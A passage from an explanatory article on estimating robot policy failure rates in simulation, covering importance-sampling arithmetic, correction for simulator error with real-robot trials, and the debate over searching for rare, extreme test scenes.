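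In the kitchen, suppose the program starts the reach at a random moment in the first 25 seconds, so 4% of its scenes have a reach between 7 and 8 seconds. A tester sends half of 400 rollouts into that one second and spreads the other half over the remaining 24. Sixty fail inside the window and two outside it, a raw failure rate of 15.5%. A failure inside has a weight of 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 and one outside has a weight of 0.96/0.5 = 1.92. The estimate is

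(60 × 0.08 + 2 × 1.92) / 400 ≈ 2.2%.

The two failures outside the window account for almost half of this figure, so the estimate is much less certain than one might expect from 62 failures. The same kind of calculation works with the cross-entropy method if the tester records the probability of each draw, although the method may narrow its sampling so far that it leaves out some failing scenes. Bayesian optimisation and FATE-VLA run the candidate with the best score, so they provide no usable q.

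The estimate also depends on the program's probabilities. If 20% of reaches really happen between 7 and 8 seconds, perhaps because the arm has just moved away from the kettle, the failure rate is 6.8% instead of 2.2%. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, mention this kind of reweighting for self-driving cars and caution that the real distribution is hard to model. The failure rate per task also depends on how often anyone reaches across the table. If it happens in one task out of 50, and the arm is safe otherwise, 2.2% per reach is about one violation in 2,300 tasks.

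None of this corrects for errors in the simulator. Badithela and colleagues correct for them by repeating a random subset of the simulated scenes on the real robot. Suppose 6% of 1,000 simulated kitchen scenes fail, and the tester repeats 50 of the 1,000 on a real arm. If three of those 50 failed in simulation and five fail in reality, the simulator underestimated the failure rate by 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 10%. In their experiments, this method reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20–25%. The scenes must be drawn independently from the distribution of interest, so counterexamples found by a search can't be used as the sample.

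### Are extreme scenes worth finding?

Rare scenes matter in a large fleet. A scene that comes up once in 10,000 tasks would occur about once a day among 1,000 robots that each do ten tasks a day. Random testing would need about 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of including that scene at least once. At 30 seconds per rollout, that is more than ten days of simulation. A search that targets extreme scenes may find it in a few hundred rollouts.

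Critics of such searches object that many extreme scenes could never happen. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a search for failures in pick-and-place, acknowledges that it varies mass and size independently, although heavier objects are usually bigger. It also says its failure boundaries apply only to the simulator, which is likely to be least accurate in conditions that nobody has compared with reality. Repairs can also do harm. Fine-tuning on Q-DEG's scenes made all three models worse at the standard tasks.

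People who use such tests at work seem less worried. Khatiri and colleagues surveyed eight engineers at ANYbotics, the company that makes ANYmal, after six months of use there. The engineers rated the generated scenes 4.3 out of 5 for realism and relevance. Half were unconcerned about the gap between simulation and reality, and the other half were only slightly concerned. Some of the simulated failures later occurred on real robots. But only three of the eight had used the tool themselves, and their criticisms were that real obstacles are rarely plain boxes and cylinders, and that the tests lacked moving objects and realistic sensor noise.

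Testers can answer part of the objection before the search by tying related quantities together, for example by computing a mug's mass from its size. They can answer more of it afterwards by gradually making a failing scene more ordinary. Suppose the arm comes too close to a hand that moves at 1.2 m per second, the fastest the kitchen test allows. The tester repeats the scene at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 m per second. If the arm still fails at 0.6, the problem also occurs at an everyday speed. If it fails only above 1.1, the tester can record that limit, and someone who knows the kitchen can say whether people there ever reach that fast.
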